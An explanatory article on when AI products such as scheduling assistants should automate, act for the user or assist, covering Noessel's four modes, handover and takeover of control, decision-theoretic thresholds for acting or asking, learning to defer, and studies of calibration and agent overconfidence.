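# When an AI product should automate, act for its user or assist, and how control passes between person and system

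## The four modes and what it means to shift between them

Machines and software divide work with people in different ways. A map application gives directions while the driver steers. A spam filter sorts mail while its owner does something else. A pacemaker keeps a heart in rhythm without anyone operating it. A product's *mode* is how it divides work between person and system at a given moment. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) products now have to choose a mode for tasks that people mostly did themselves until recently, such as writing to clients, buying tickets and editing files.

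In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better, and engineers used such lists to assign each part of a job to one or the other. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) remark in the textbook chapter *Automation* that this sounds good in theory but is difficult in practice. The right division also changes with the task and with what the user wants at the time. A program that can safely reschedule coffee with a colleague may not be safe to trust with a job interview, and a user who welcomed the help on Monday may want to do everything by hand on Friday.

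A scheduling assistant is a program that reads its user's mail, proposes meetings, sends invitations and moves appointments. Although it is called an assistant, it can work in any of four modes.

### From the hammer to the pacemaker

The four-part model comes from Christopher Noessel, an interaction designer who spent years at IBM. He named the modes manual, assistive, agentive and automatic in an interview with Abel (*In a World Enabled by Artificial Intelligence, Technical Content Should Become Agentive*). In 2026, he told Martelaro and Saffer, who host a podcast on AI and design, that the modes can be ordered by the user's agency, roughly the power to decide and act. The user has all of it with a manual tool, more than half with an assistant and less than half with an agent. With an automatic system, the user has almost none, and the people who built the system hold what remains.

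A hammer is a simple example of a manual tool. An assistant helps while the person is doing the task. In *Sample Chapter*, the opening of the book *Designing Assistant Technology*, Noessel (2026) recalls printing routes from the Google Maps website before a trip. The printout was a reference, but the map became an assistant when it arrived on the iPhone in 2007 and could help during the drive. An agent does the task for the user, according to the user's preferences and usually out of sight. An automatic system, such as an automatic door, does the task without user involvement in normal operation.

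*Fait Accompli*, a chapter of Noessel's 2017 book *Designing Agentive Technology*, distinguishes an assistant from an agent using the example of a traveller who wants an international ticket to a favourite destination. An assistant lays out the options and their trade-offs, so that the traveller can choose one without overpaying or ending up with five layovers. An agent monitors the airlines' offers over days or weeks and notifies the traveller when it finds a ticket that fits their preferences. If it is very confident and the traveller has authorised it, it may already have bought the ticket.

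Confidence and permission are separate conditions. Confidence is the probability a system assigns to being right, and a system can assign a near-certain probability to a fare being a bargain without having permission to spend money. The purchase is also optional in Noessel's account. An agent that only reports the fare has still done the watching, which an assistant leaves to the traveller. One errand can therefore combine two modes, an agentive search followed by a purchase the traveller makes by hand, so it is more useful to ask which mode each step is in than which mode the whole product is in.

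### How an agentive product works

An agentive product monitors a stream of data for a trigger. The stream may be as simple as the time of day or as large as the contents of the internet. When the product detects a trigger, it applies rules and exceptions to decide whether to act and how, and then it acts. The designer also creates what Noessel calls touchpoints, occasions for the user to set the agent up, check on it or correct it.

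Microsoft sells a calendar feature that fits the description closely. According to Microsoft, its AI assistant, Copilot, can reschedule personal appointments and meetings between two people when conflicts arise. The data stream is the calendar. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot can now take care of meeting conflicts in Outlook*, the trigger is another meeting that takes precedence in the same slot. The rules include the dates and times the user has marked as acceptable. The first touchpoint is the event's form, where the user turns the feature on, as Microsoft's *Automatically reschedule events* explains. The user can also look up past moves in a notifications pane and change any result in the calendar. Microsoft (2026) also put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each notice.

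Under that last post, a user reported trying the feature three times without success. One comment is weak evidence of how well the product works in general, but it illustrates a problem peculiar to agents. A person can tell at once that a hammer is broken, whereas an agent that has missed its trigger looks exactly like one that has had nothing to do. Andrew Clark's notes on *Designing Agentive Technology* list several relevant touchpoints, including a trial run before launch, some assurance that an idle agent is waiting for its trigger, and notices of successes and problems. They also list controls for pausing the agent, tuning its triggers, taking the task over and giving it back.

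Noessel compares an agent to a valet and a tool to a hammer. A hammer needs a good grip and instant feedback because its user holds it the whole time. A valet's employer is mostly not looking, so the designer of an agent focuses on making setup easy and the few moments of contact clear enough that the user can keep the agent on track.

### Agentive, automated, agentic

Although an agent may work out of sight, Noessel distinguishes it from automation by its purpose. Automation aims to remove the human from the system, whereas agentive technology serves a human. Noessel's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a pet feeder. The owner specifies how the machine should feed the cat and the machine does most of the rest, but the owner still has to refill it, free food stuck in its rotors, and now and then pause or change the schedule. The owner's role in maintaining and customising the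 feeder distinguishes it from automation, and most of the design work goes into supporting that role.

Hornbæk and colleagues use an older and wider definition, under which automation is any device or system that partly or fully carries out a function that a human operator once performed or conceivably could. Pet feeders and spam filters both qualify, and agentive technology becomes one kind of automation. It matters little which usage is correct, but the narrow sense is more useful for choosing a mode because it directs attention to whether anyone can adjust the system.

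The mode also depends on whose perspective one takes. If the scheduling assistant moves a meeting between its user and a colleague, the move is agentive for the user, who set the rules and can change them. For the colleague, it is close to automation, because they didn't set the rules, can't change them, and just receive a new time.

"Agentic" has a different meaning from "agentive", and the similarity between the words causes confusion. Noessel (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions*, uses "agentic" for the architecture behind a product and "agentive" for the front end, the part the user deals with. A scheduling assistant is agentic if a model inside it plans a series of steps and calls on tools such as the calendar and the mail server. It could do all that and still only assist, offering three possible times while the user writes a message. The pet feeder is agentive but not agentic, because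 it runs on just a timer and a motor.

Other sources use these terms less consistently. IBM's *What is agentic architecture?* uses "agentic" for the structure of AI systems, as Noessel does, but describes agentic AI as performing tasks autonomously on a user's behalf, which overlaps with Noessel's "agentive". *Agentive AI vs Agentic AI*, a post by the software firm Creole Studios, nearly reverses Noessel's meaning of "agentive" by using it for AI that assists people under their direction. One of its examples is Google Maps, which is Noessel's model of an assistant. Anyone reading product literature should check what the product does before trusting either label.

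### Where the boundaries blur

Noessel treats agency as a spectrum and concedes that a philosopher could argue that a light switch is an agent, since it monitors its own position and turns on the lamp. But Noessel intends the concept to help designers see options, such as replacing the switch with a motion detector, so it does not need to classify every object.

Some ordinary features are also hard to classify. A web search is a tool, because the user asks and gets an answer at once. If the user saves that search so that it keeps running and emails new results, it becomes an agent. Autocorrect on a phone is harder to place. Noessel (2017), in *Designing Agentive Technology*, calls it closer to assistive technology, and it does work while the user is typing. But it also behaves like an agent, because people are paying attention to their message rather than to the system and often don't notice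 a correction until after they have sent it.

Products also switch modes on purpose, and *Designing Assistant Technology* acknowledges that sophisticated ones move between assistant, agentive and manual use. The Kirkus review of the book repeats Noessel's comparison of an assistant to a hunting dog, which works alongside its owner, and of an agent to a guard dog, which has a wider remit and more autonomy.

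### One meeting in four modes

A client writes to ask for a call at two o'clock on Thursday. The user of the scheduling assistant already has a weekly one-to-one with a colleague at that hour, which has to move because the client matters more.

| Mode | What the user does | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Notices the clash, hunts for a free hour, writes to the colleague, changes the entry | Displays the calendar |
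| Assistance | Reads the client's message, picks a new time from those offered, edits the note and sends it | Marks the clash, lists hours when both people are free, drafts a note to the colleague |
| Agentive | Has said beforehand that one-to-ones may move within the week; reads the notice afterwards and can reverse the move | Finds the clash, moves the one-to-one to Friday at ten, sends the new invitation, reports what it did |
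| Automation | Nothing | Applies a company-wide rule that client calls displace internal meetings, with no settings for the individual user |

A common hybrid sits between the assistance and agentive rows. The system works out the whole move, including the new time and the message, then shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow that one action before the system takes it. The user doesn't do the task but still has to keep it in mind. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a rival scheme with five levels named after the user's role. It gives this arrangement its own level, with the user as "approver". At a lower level, the user is a "collaborator" who plans and works jointly with the agent and can take over its work at any point. That scheme makes finer distinctions than Noessel's about how people supervise an agent, but Noessel's puts more weight on whether the user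 is paying attention to the task at all, which matters for most of the disputes about mode.

### Three decisions for a product team

Noessel told Abel that any product needs to shift smoothly among the four modes. A team that accepts this has three separate decisions to make.

The team must first pick a starting mode. For a recurring task that a computer can carry out, Noessel's questions to Abel can guide the choice. The first is whether the user can delegate the task. If law, ethics or liability forbids that, the product should assist a person instead. The second is whether there is a trigger that a computer can detect with confidence, because an agent needs one to act at the right time. The third is whether the task needs the user's input. If it does, the agentive mode fits. If the task is so mundane, technical or critical that nobody should have to attend to it, the product should automate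 it. Moving a weekly one-to-one easily passes the first two tests, and it suits the agentive mode because people care when they meet. A disciplinary hearing probably fails the first test. "The user is too tired for this meeting" fails the second because a computer cannot detect it with confidence.

Once these questions have placed a task in a mode, the second decision is what should change that mode later. Plausible triggers include a drop in the system's confidence, a rise in the harm an error would do, and a change in the user's own behaviour. If the user has reversed a calendar assistant's last three moves, the assistant's rules may be wrong, or the user may just have had an odd week. Writing about aircraft that monitor their pilots, Vogl (2026) stresses in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* that evidence of a change in the operator is not evidence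 that intervening would help, and does not give the system authority to intervene. The same distinction applies to calendar assistants.

In a *handover*, the system passes a task to a person. In a *takeover*, the person assumes control, whether or not the system asked. In a *handback*, the person returns control to the system. Any of these changes can be complicated, because the task is often half done when control passes. Suppose the assistant has written to the colleague proposing Friday at ten, and the user, unaware of the message, opens the calendar and drags the one-to-one to Wednesday. It is then unclear whether the Friday offer still stands, who should tell the colleague, and whether the assistant may move the meeting again once the user has finished. Noessel, who gave handoff and takeback their own chapter in the 2017 book, asked similar questions about autopilots: how a person learns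 the current state, what the options are, and whether taking control requires a deliberate step or just a hand on the wheel.

### Adaptive, adaptable and fixed

Products also differ in who changes the mode. *AnAmeter* (2009), a paper on measuring adaptation in user interfaces, gives the standard definitions: a system is *adaptive* if it initiates the adaptation itself and *adaptable* if the user requests it. A product is *fixed* if its mode stays as the designer set it. If an adaptive scheduling assistant became unsure which of two appointments mattered more, it would stop moving meetings and start asking the user. An adaptable one would wait for the user to change the mode. A fixed one might always draft messages without sending them.

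*Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022) compares all three in an experiment with steering systems. In it, 24 people drove a simulated road at a constant 100 kilometres an hour. The steering had a low setting, which needs large turns of the wheel, and a high one, which responds to small turns. Each person drove once with each setting fixed, once with the car switching between them at predetermined places, and once with a button for switching and an arrow on the dashboard advising when to press it. On curves, drivers kept their lane better and reported less effort when the car switched by itself than when they used the button. A substantial portion still ranked the self-switching system low.

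The result is suggestive, but the test favoured machine-initiated switching because the researchers had chosen the switching points to suit the road, so the car never had to judge when to switch. Melman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which machine-initiated changes raised workload because participants found the triggers confusing or inappropriate. Giving up control of a steering ratio is also a much smaller step than giving up a task. In the button condition, the car advised a change and the driver decided whether to make it, which shows that detecting the need for a change and making the change can be assigned to different parties.

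Real products mix the types. Microsoft's designers limited Copilot's rescheduling to personal appointments and two-person meetings, and the user turns it on for each of these events. Later in 2026, Microsoft began offering plain-language rules under which Copilot accepts, follows or declines meetings, which lets the user decide more.

Researchers and designers disagree about who should have the main say:

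- The system should choose, weighing its confidence against the cost of a wrong action and the cost of an interruption.
- The user should choose, through controls such as the "autonomy dial" in Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026), where autonomy is a privilege the user grants.
- The designer should fix the mode for each task by what an error would cost, often with the help of "levels of automation", a scale from fully manual to fully autonomous.
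- Assistance should be the standing default, because people who hand over a task may lose the skill to do it, a worry at the centre of Noessel's 2026 book.
- The agent should do the task but submit risky actions for checking, either to the user or to an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks them in the user's place.

Several of these positions depend on a person stepping in when the system fails. Noessel doubted in 2017 that a driver who is just sitting there could pay attention for a whole car trip.

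## The case for letting the system choose from its confidence

The main argument for letting the system choose is that the right mode can change often. For a scheduling assistant, it can change from one message to the next, and few users would put up with adjusting a setting each time. When a message arrives, the system can instead estimate how likely the user is to want something done, compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of failing to act, and choose the best option. Computer scientists developed this approach in the 1990s and tested it on scheduling assistants. In 2026, several research groups applied it to agents that run on large language models.

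### Maes's two thresholds

In a 1994 article, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab proposed software agents that work beside the user like a personal assistant, sorting mail, arranging meetings, filtering news and choosing books and music. According to Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of course notes on the article, Maes wanted to solve two problems: an agent needs enough knowledge to help (competence), and the user must be comfortable delegating to it (trust). Maes proposed to solve both with an agent that starts out knowing very little and learns by watching the user, who becomes familiar with how it behaves as it learns.

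Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, describe two prototypes, a mail clerk and a calendar manager. Each time the user does something, the agent stores a description of the situation together with the action. For the calendar manager, the description has 32 details about the meeting, any meetings it conflicts with, and the user's day and week, as Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, explain. When a new invitation arrives, the agent finds the five most similar situations in its memory and predicts the action they best support. It also computes a confidence score:

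$$\text{confidence} = \left(1 - \frac{d_{\text{same}}/n_{\text{same}}}{d_{\text{other}}/n_{\text{other}}}\right) \times \frac{n_{\text{same}} + n_{\text{other}}}{5}$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the nearest past situation in which the user took the predicted action, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the nearest one in which the user did something else. The two $n$ terms count how many of the five situations fall in each group, leaving out any that are too distant to be relevant. Suppose the user accepted four of the five similar invitations, the closest at a distance of 2, and declined the fifth, at a distance of 6. The confidence is then about 0.92. If only two of the accepted invitations and the declined one are close enough to count, it drops to 0.50, because the agent has less relevant experience.

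The user sets two thresholds on this score. The agent suggests an action when the score is above the "tell-me" threshold. It acts without asking when the score is above the higher "do-it" threshold, and records the action in a report the user can read later. Each kind of action has its own thresholds, so a user can require more confidence before the agent does something that is hard to reverse. A user could also let the calendar agent act alone only on meetings that are some time away.

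This arrangement lets people delegate gradually. Someone who doesn't trust the agent yet can set the do-it threshold so high that the agent only makes suggestions, then lower it after seeing enough good ones. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who preferred to give users better direct controls, warned that people would feel they had lost control if an agent had a lot of autonomy from the start, and Maes and Kozierok accepted this.

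In an early test, seven calendar agents worked through several months' worth of meetings and came to make mostly correct predictions. Their confidence was usually high when a prediction was right and nearly always low when it was wrong. But Kozierok and Maes had invented the users, a research group of a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a timetable and preferences, and chose everyone's responses to fit. They expected the agents to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent.

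A confidence score of 0.92 means that the past cases are close and mostly agree, not that the agent has a 92% probability of being right. To help users set the thresholds, the researchers showed them a graph of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong. This works once the agent has a history to show, but users must still judge by eye how much more confidence to require when a mistake would be serious.

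### LookOut

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research turned that judgement into a calculation. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* gives twelve principles for interfaces in which either the person or the system may make the next move. They include considering uncertainty about the user's goals, asking when a question would settle an important doubt, and making it easy to start or stop the service by hand. The running example is LookOut, a program that added automated scheduling to Microsoft's Outlook.

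When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two kinds of text from labelled examples. The initial training set was about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then wait, ask whether the user wanted help, or go ahead without asking.

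If LookOut went ahead, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment form, which the user could edit and save. It interpreted dates relative to when the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. When it couldn't identify a particular day and time, it showed the user the most relevant week. Horvitz's principle is that a system should do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. A modern scheduling assistant could likewise list free hours when it can't tell which one the user would prefer. The system's confidence then determines both whether it acts and how much of the task it does.

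LookOut also tried to offer help at a good moment. Horvitz timed how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service, and found that the time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with longer messages. It also kept learning from its users. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another example of one that called for scheduling.

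At most, LookOut prepared an appointment for the user to check and save, which is assistance rather than agentive mode. If it guessed wrong, the user had to close an unwanted window. An assistant that sends invitations can do much more damage. The paper includes no trial of whether people got more done with LookOut than with a fixed setting, so its main contribution to the debate is the method for choosing, which applies whether a wrong action would do little harm or a lot.

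### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the user has a certain goal, such as moving a meeting. The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two possible results, with each result counting in proportion to its probability:

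$$EU(\text{act}) = p \cdot u(\text{act, goal}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{act, no goal})$$

$$EU(\text{no act}) = p \cdot u(\text{no act, goal}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{no act, no goal})$$

The system should act when acting has the higher expected utility. At the threshold, $p^*$, the two are equal. Setting them equal and collecting the terms gives:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\text{no act, no goal}) - u(\text{act, no goal})}{[u(\text{no act, no goal}) - u(\text{act, no goal})] + [u(\text{act, goal}) - u(\text{no act, goal})]}$$

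The formula for the threshold simplifies to $H/(H+B)$. Here $H$ is the harm of acting when the user didn't want it, compared with leaving things alone, and $B$ is the benefit of acting when the user did want it.

The rule is more practical because it depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. A product team may not know whether an unwanted calendar change has a utility of 0.1 or 0.3, but it can probably estimate how the harm of an unwanted change compares with the benefit of a welcome one. If they are equal, the system should act when its confidence is above 0.5. If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold rises to 0.8, and if nine times, to 0.9.

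### Whether to move the one-to-one

In the earlier example, a client's call clashes with the user's weekly one-to-one, and the assistant has to decide whether to move the one-to-one. The utilities below are illustrative.

| Option | The user wants the meeting moved | The user doesn't want it moved |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If the system waits when the user wants it to act, the harm is limited because the user can still do the task themselves. Asking is never the best choice in hindsight, since it interrupts the user, but it is never very bad either.

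If the assistant can only act or wait, the harm of an unwanted action is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 and the benefit of a wanted one is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The threshold is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

Allowing the assistant to ask replaces this threshold with two others. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.5*p*, asking has 0.7 + 0.1*p*, and acting has *p*. The assistant should therefore wait when *p* is below 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78. The gain from asking is largest at the old threshold of 0.6, where acting and waiting are each worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.76.

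Suppose the user can easily undo an unwanted move, which raises the utility of such a move from 0 to 0.6. Acting is now worth 0.6 + 0.4*p*, and all three lines cross at 0.33, so the assistant should wait below 0.33, act above it and never ask. The lines meet at a single point only because of the values chosen here. If the utility rose only to 0.5, the assistant should still ask between 0.33 and 0.5. If it rose to 0.7, the assistant should act above 0.25 and never ask.

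A good undo button can therefore replace many questions, provided it undoes the whole action. The user can easily drag a calendar entry back to Thursday, but the colleague has already read the invitation for Friday and may have rearranged other things around it. The assistant could reasonably change a private entry at 0.4 confidence and still ask at 0.7 before writing to anyone else.

The thresholds also change with the user's circumstances. Horvitz points out that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. If that lowers the utility of waiting when the user wants the move from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold for acting when the system can't ask falls from 0.6 to 0.5. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. Questions are also more disruptive then. If both utilities for asking drop by 0.2 in the original example,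 asking is never the best choice. Even at a probability of 0.6, where it comes closest, asking would be worth 0.56, while acting and waiting would each be worth 0.6.

The system chooses the action under this scheme, but the user can set the terms for that choice. LookOut had default utilities, which users could replace with their own. They could also skip the calculation and directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. Lumière, an earlier project by Horvitz and others, was the research behind Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated helper that many people remember as a paperclip. *Making Agents Less Annoying* notes the irony that Lumière also had a "volume control" for changing how confident the system had to be before it offered help.

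### How much a question is worth

The table's utilities for asking assume that the user answers truthfully, that the assistant then does the right thing, and that the interruption lowers utility by 0.2. This gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if the user wants the move and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if not. Real questions vary in how much they help the assistant decide. "Shall I move it?" may settle the matter, while "How important is this colleague?" may leave the assistant just as unsure what to do.

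Decision theorists measure the difference with the *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when a language-model agent should ask. In their notation, $b$ is the agent's current belief about what the user wants, $V(b)$ is the expected utility of the best action given that belief, and $b_y$ is the belief after hearing answer $y$ to question $q$:

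$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent asks its best question if the answer is worth more than the burden on the user, and otherwise acts. In the calendar example, at a probability of 0.6, the assistant can expect a value of 0.6 without asking. With a truthful answer, it would get a value of 1 six times in ten and 0.9 four times in ten, an average of 0.96. The answer is therefore worth 0.36, well above the burden of 0.2. With easy undo, an answer is worth at most 0.2, which exactly equals the burden, so the three lines met at one point.

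A language model supplies the quantities in the formula. It estimates how likely each possible user intention is, generates possible answers to a question, and estimates the probabilities again for each answer. Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online from vague instructions. They compared it with other approaches, including agents that asked a fixed number of questions and agents that asked until their confidence passed a fixed threshold. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

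Fixed thresholds also did well, provided the researchers chose the right one for each task and each cost of asking. In a test that mixed animals and diseases, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best alternative was a confidence threshold of 0.9 when each question cost 0.01, and 0.5 when each cost 0.10. Horvitz's argument predicts this, since the threshold depends on the costs. That dependence is a problem for any product that uses one threshold for everything.

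The same test also showed that the new method did poorly when the penalty for asking a question was higher. It beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 but lost by 0.90 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything would have scored 0. The method was probably asking too much at the higher penalties. A wrong estimate of what an answer is worth wastes the user's time just as a badly chosen threshold does.

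*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to corrections. If the user can correct an action afterwards, acting is also a way to find out what they want. The paper's system, REVOIR, compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. In one experiment, a small Llama model answered ambiguous questions. Allowing users to correct it reduced the total clarification needed, counting both questions and corrections, under REVOIR but increased it under every other method. This fits the calendar example, where the system had no reason to ask because its action was easy to undo.

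In another experiment, REVOIR planned cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about six percentage points. In the question-answering test, models set to reason for longer asked very few questions and gained little in correctness.

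Both experiments used language models to simulate users. For question answering, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulation with human annotators, who agreed with it about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This agreement is fair support for the simulated answers, but it doesn't measure how much a question annoys a busy person. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one.

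It is also hard to know whether an agent asked about the right things. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) proposes a benchmark, Ask2Decide, to measure this. An agent has to make a plan, but some of the relevant facts are known only to a person. For each fact, a solver calculates how much worse the plan could turn out if that fact stays hidden. The benchmark also includes control facts that make no difference to the plan, so an agent can't score well just by asking about everything.

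### Learning to defer

Horvitz's probability is about the user's goal, but a system can also be unsure of its answer. The assistant may be confident that its user wants to resolve a clash between two appointments but unsure which one matters more. It then has to estimate whether the user is more likely to choose correctly.

The traditional approach, *rejection learning*, lets a model decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 0.1 for declining and 1 for a mistake, the model should answer whenever it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argues that this ignores the person who must then make the decision and may make it badly. If a model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, for example, passing those cases to a doctor helps only if the doctor is better at them. The paper therefore proposes *learning to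 defer*, in which a model uses the person's errors as well as its own to learn when to pass on a case. It shows that rejection learning is the special case in which the person's loss is the same for every example.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove what the best rule is when all mistakes are equally bad. The system should defer when its chance of being right is no higher than the person's. They also allow for a cost of consulting the person. If the model is right with probability $m$, the person with probability $h$, and asking costs $c$, the expected loss is $1 - m$ if the model decides and $1 - h + c$ if the person does. The model should therefore act when:

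$$m > h - c$$

For example, suppose the user picks the more important appointment 90 per cent of the time, and an interruption is a tenth as bad as a mistake. The threshold is then 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. An assistant with a 0.85 chance of being right should act, even though the user would be right more often, because the small gain in accuracy from asking doesn't justify the interruption. An assistant with a 0.75 chance should defer to the user.

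The threshold depends on how good the person is at each kind of decision. If the same user works out a client's time zone correctly only 70 per cent of the time, the assistant should act on time zones when its confidence is above 0.60. The user is almost by definition right about pure preferences, such as whether to meet on Wednesday or Friday, so the threshold there is about 0.90, the same as in rejection learning. An assistant that is 0.75 confident about both should therefore act on the time zone but not on the day.

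The designer may also want to treat human and machine mistakes differently. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring as a weight times the expert's error, plus a fixed amount for consulting the expert. A weight below 1 would suit a company that considers a user's mistake less serious than one its software makes.

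One way to decide when to defer is to train a model as usual, estimate the person's accuracy separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the person is perfect on the larger one. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. Training it together with the rule for deferring lets it leave the larger group to the person and concentrate on the smaller one. This matters less for a very capable model, though the person may still have information the model lacks, such as having heard in the corridor that a colleague is about to resign.

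Madras and colleagues tested their approach with simulated decision-makers, including biased and inconsistent ones, and found that letting the system defer to them improved accuracy, fairness or both. The hard part for a scheduling product would be getting the data, because the method needs examples of the person's decisions along with the correct answers, and calendars rarely record which of two meetings should have moved.

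### What the rule needs

A threshold only works as intended if the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Suppose the assistant in the original calendar example reports 0.8 in cases where the user wants the move only 60 per cent of the time. It acts and gets an average utility of 0.6, when asking would have got 0.76. Underconfidence also lowers utility. If the assistant reports 0.7 when the true figure is 90 per cent, it asks and gets 0.79 instead of 0.9. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much. Even a well-calibrated system can become miscalibrated as the user's habits change, which is partly why Maes and Kozierok had their agents delete the oldest examples.

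The rule also needs utilities, and researchers have mostly had to make them up. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, in their question-answering test, penalize messages that exceed a certain number of words. Both methods are reasonable for an experiment, but neither accounts for a question being more disruptive during a presentation than over coffee. The utilities are also normally the user's, so the calculation leaves out the colleague who loses a Friday morning unless somebody includes that loss.

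*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison of acting, asking and waiting to language-model agents, and argues that a lack of authorisation can't be treated as just a penalty that a large enough benefit could outweigh. In the calendar example, if the designer discouraged unauthorised moves by taking 0.1 off the utility of acting, the assistant would still make them whenever its confidence was above 0.89. It is safer to remove forbidden actions before comparing the remaining options. *Proactive Service Agents* also defines a limit on the probability of a severe loss, which would help with actions that usually save a few minutes but occasionally lose a client.

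Finally, the user must be able to follow what the system is doing. The system asks a question about an email with a probability of 0.77 but moves a meeting for a nearly identical one at 0.79. Prototypes from the 1990s had some ways to explain such differences. Maes and Kozierok's agents could justify a suggestion by pointing to similar situations in which the user had done the same thing. In LookOut's manual setting, the system took no action uninvited but could display a red check mark whenever it would have acted, and the user could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. These features help explain a change in the probability, but they help less when the threshold has moved because the system judged the user to be in a hurry. The user may then find nothing in the email to explain why the assistant asked last week and acted today.

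## Whether an AI system's confidence is good enough to choose by

In the calendar example, the assistant acts when its confidence is above 0.78 and asks when it is between 0.33 and 0.78. But a score of 0.8 could mean 80 per cent confidence that its answer is correct (for example, that both people are free on Friday at ten), that the user wants the one-to-one moved, or that the user has authorised it to move meetings without asking.

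High confidence of one kind doesn't make up for low confidence of another. A free hour doesn't justify moving a meeting the user would rather keep where it is, and a user who would welcome the move may still not want software to write to colleagues. Each kind also needs its own check. The calendar shows whether Friday at ten is free, only the user knows whether they want the move, and whether the system may make it depends on what the user or their employer has authorised.

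### How miscalibration changes the mode

An overconfident assistant acts when it should ask, even if its threshold for acting is correct. Suppose users want only 70 per cent of the moves it rates at 0.9. It makes all of them, although it should ask first when the true rate is 0.7.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in an assistant's probability estimates shifts its effective threshold by the same amount. If the assistant overestimates every probability by 0.2, a threshold of 0.78 works like one of 0.58.

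A designer can correct inaccurate confidence estimates if they at least put cases in the right order. If users want 70 per cent of the moves rated 0.9 and 40 per cent of those rated 0.6, the designer can replace 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.4, which is called recalibration. If users want 55 per cent of both groups, recalibration won't help, because the ratings don't separate the moves users want from those they don't.

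Researchers therefore measure ranking separately from calibration. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across groups of similar ratings. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and a constant rating of 0.5 scores 0.25.

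### Agents' estimates of their own success

Self-assessment is hard on long tasks because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 programming tasks that required changing 107 lines of code on average. Another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, during it or after reading the finished code. This second agent could inspect files but not run tests.

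In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked newer models for estimates before they started command-line tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares a model's stated chances of success with its results on 87 open conjectures, of which it solved nine.

| Model | Task | Average estimate minus success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Large code changes, judged afterwards | 38 |
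| Gemini 3 Pro | The same | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | 34 |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks, easier and harder sets | 13 and 15 |
| Tmax-9B (small model) | The same | 22 and 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (small model) | The same | 38 and 41 |
| A frontier model | Open conjectures | 51 |

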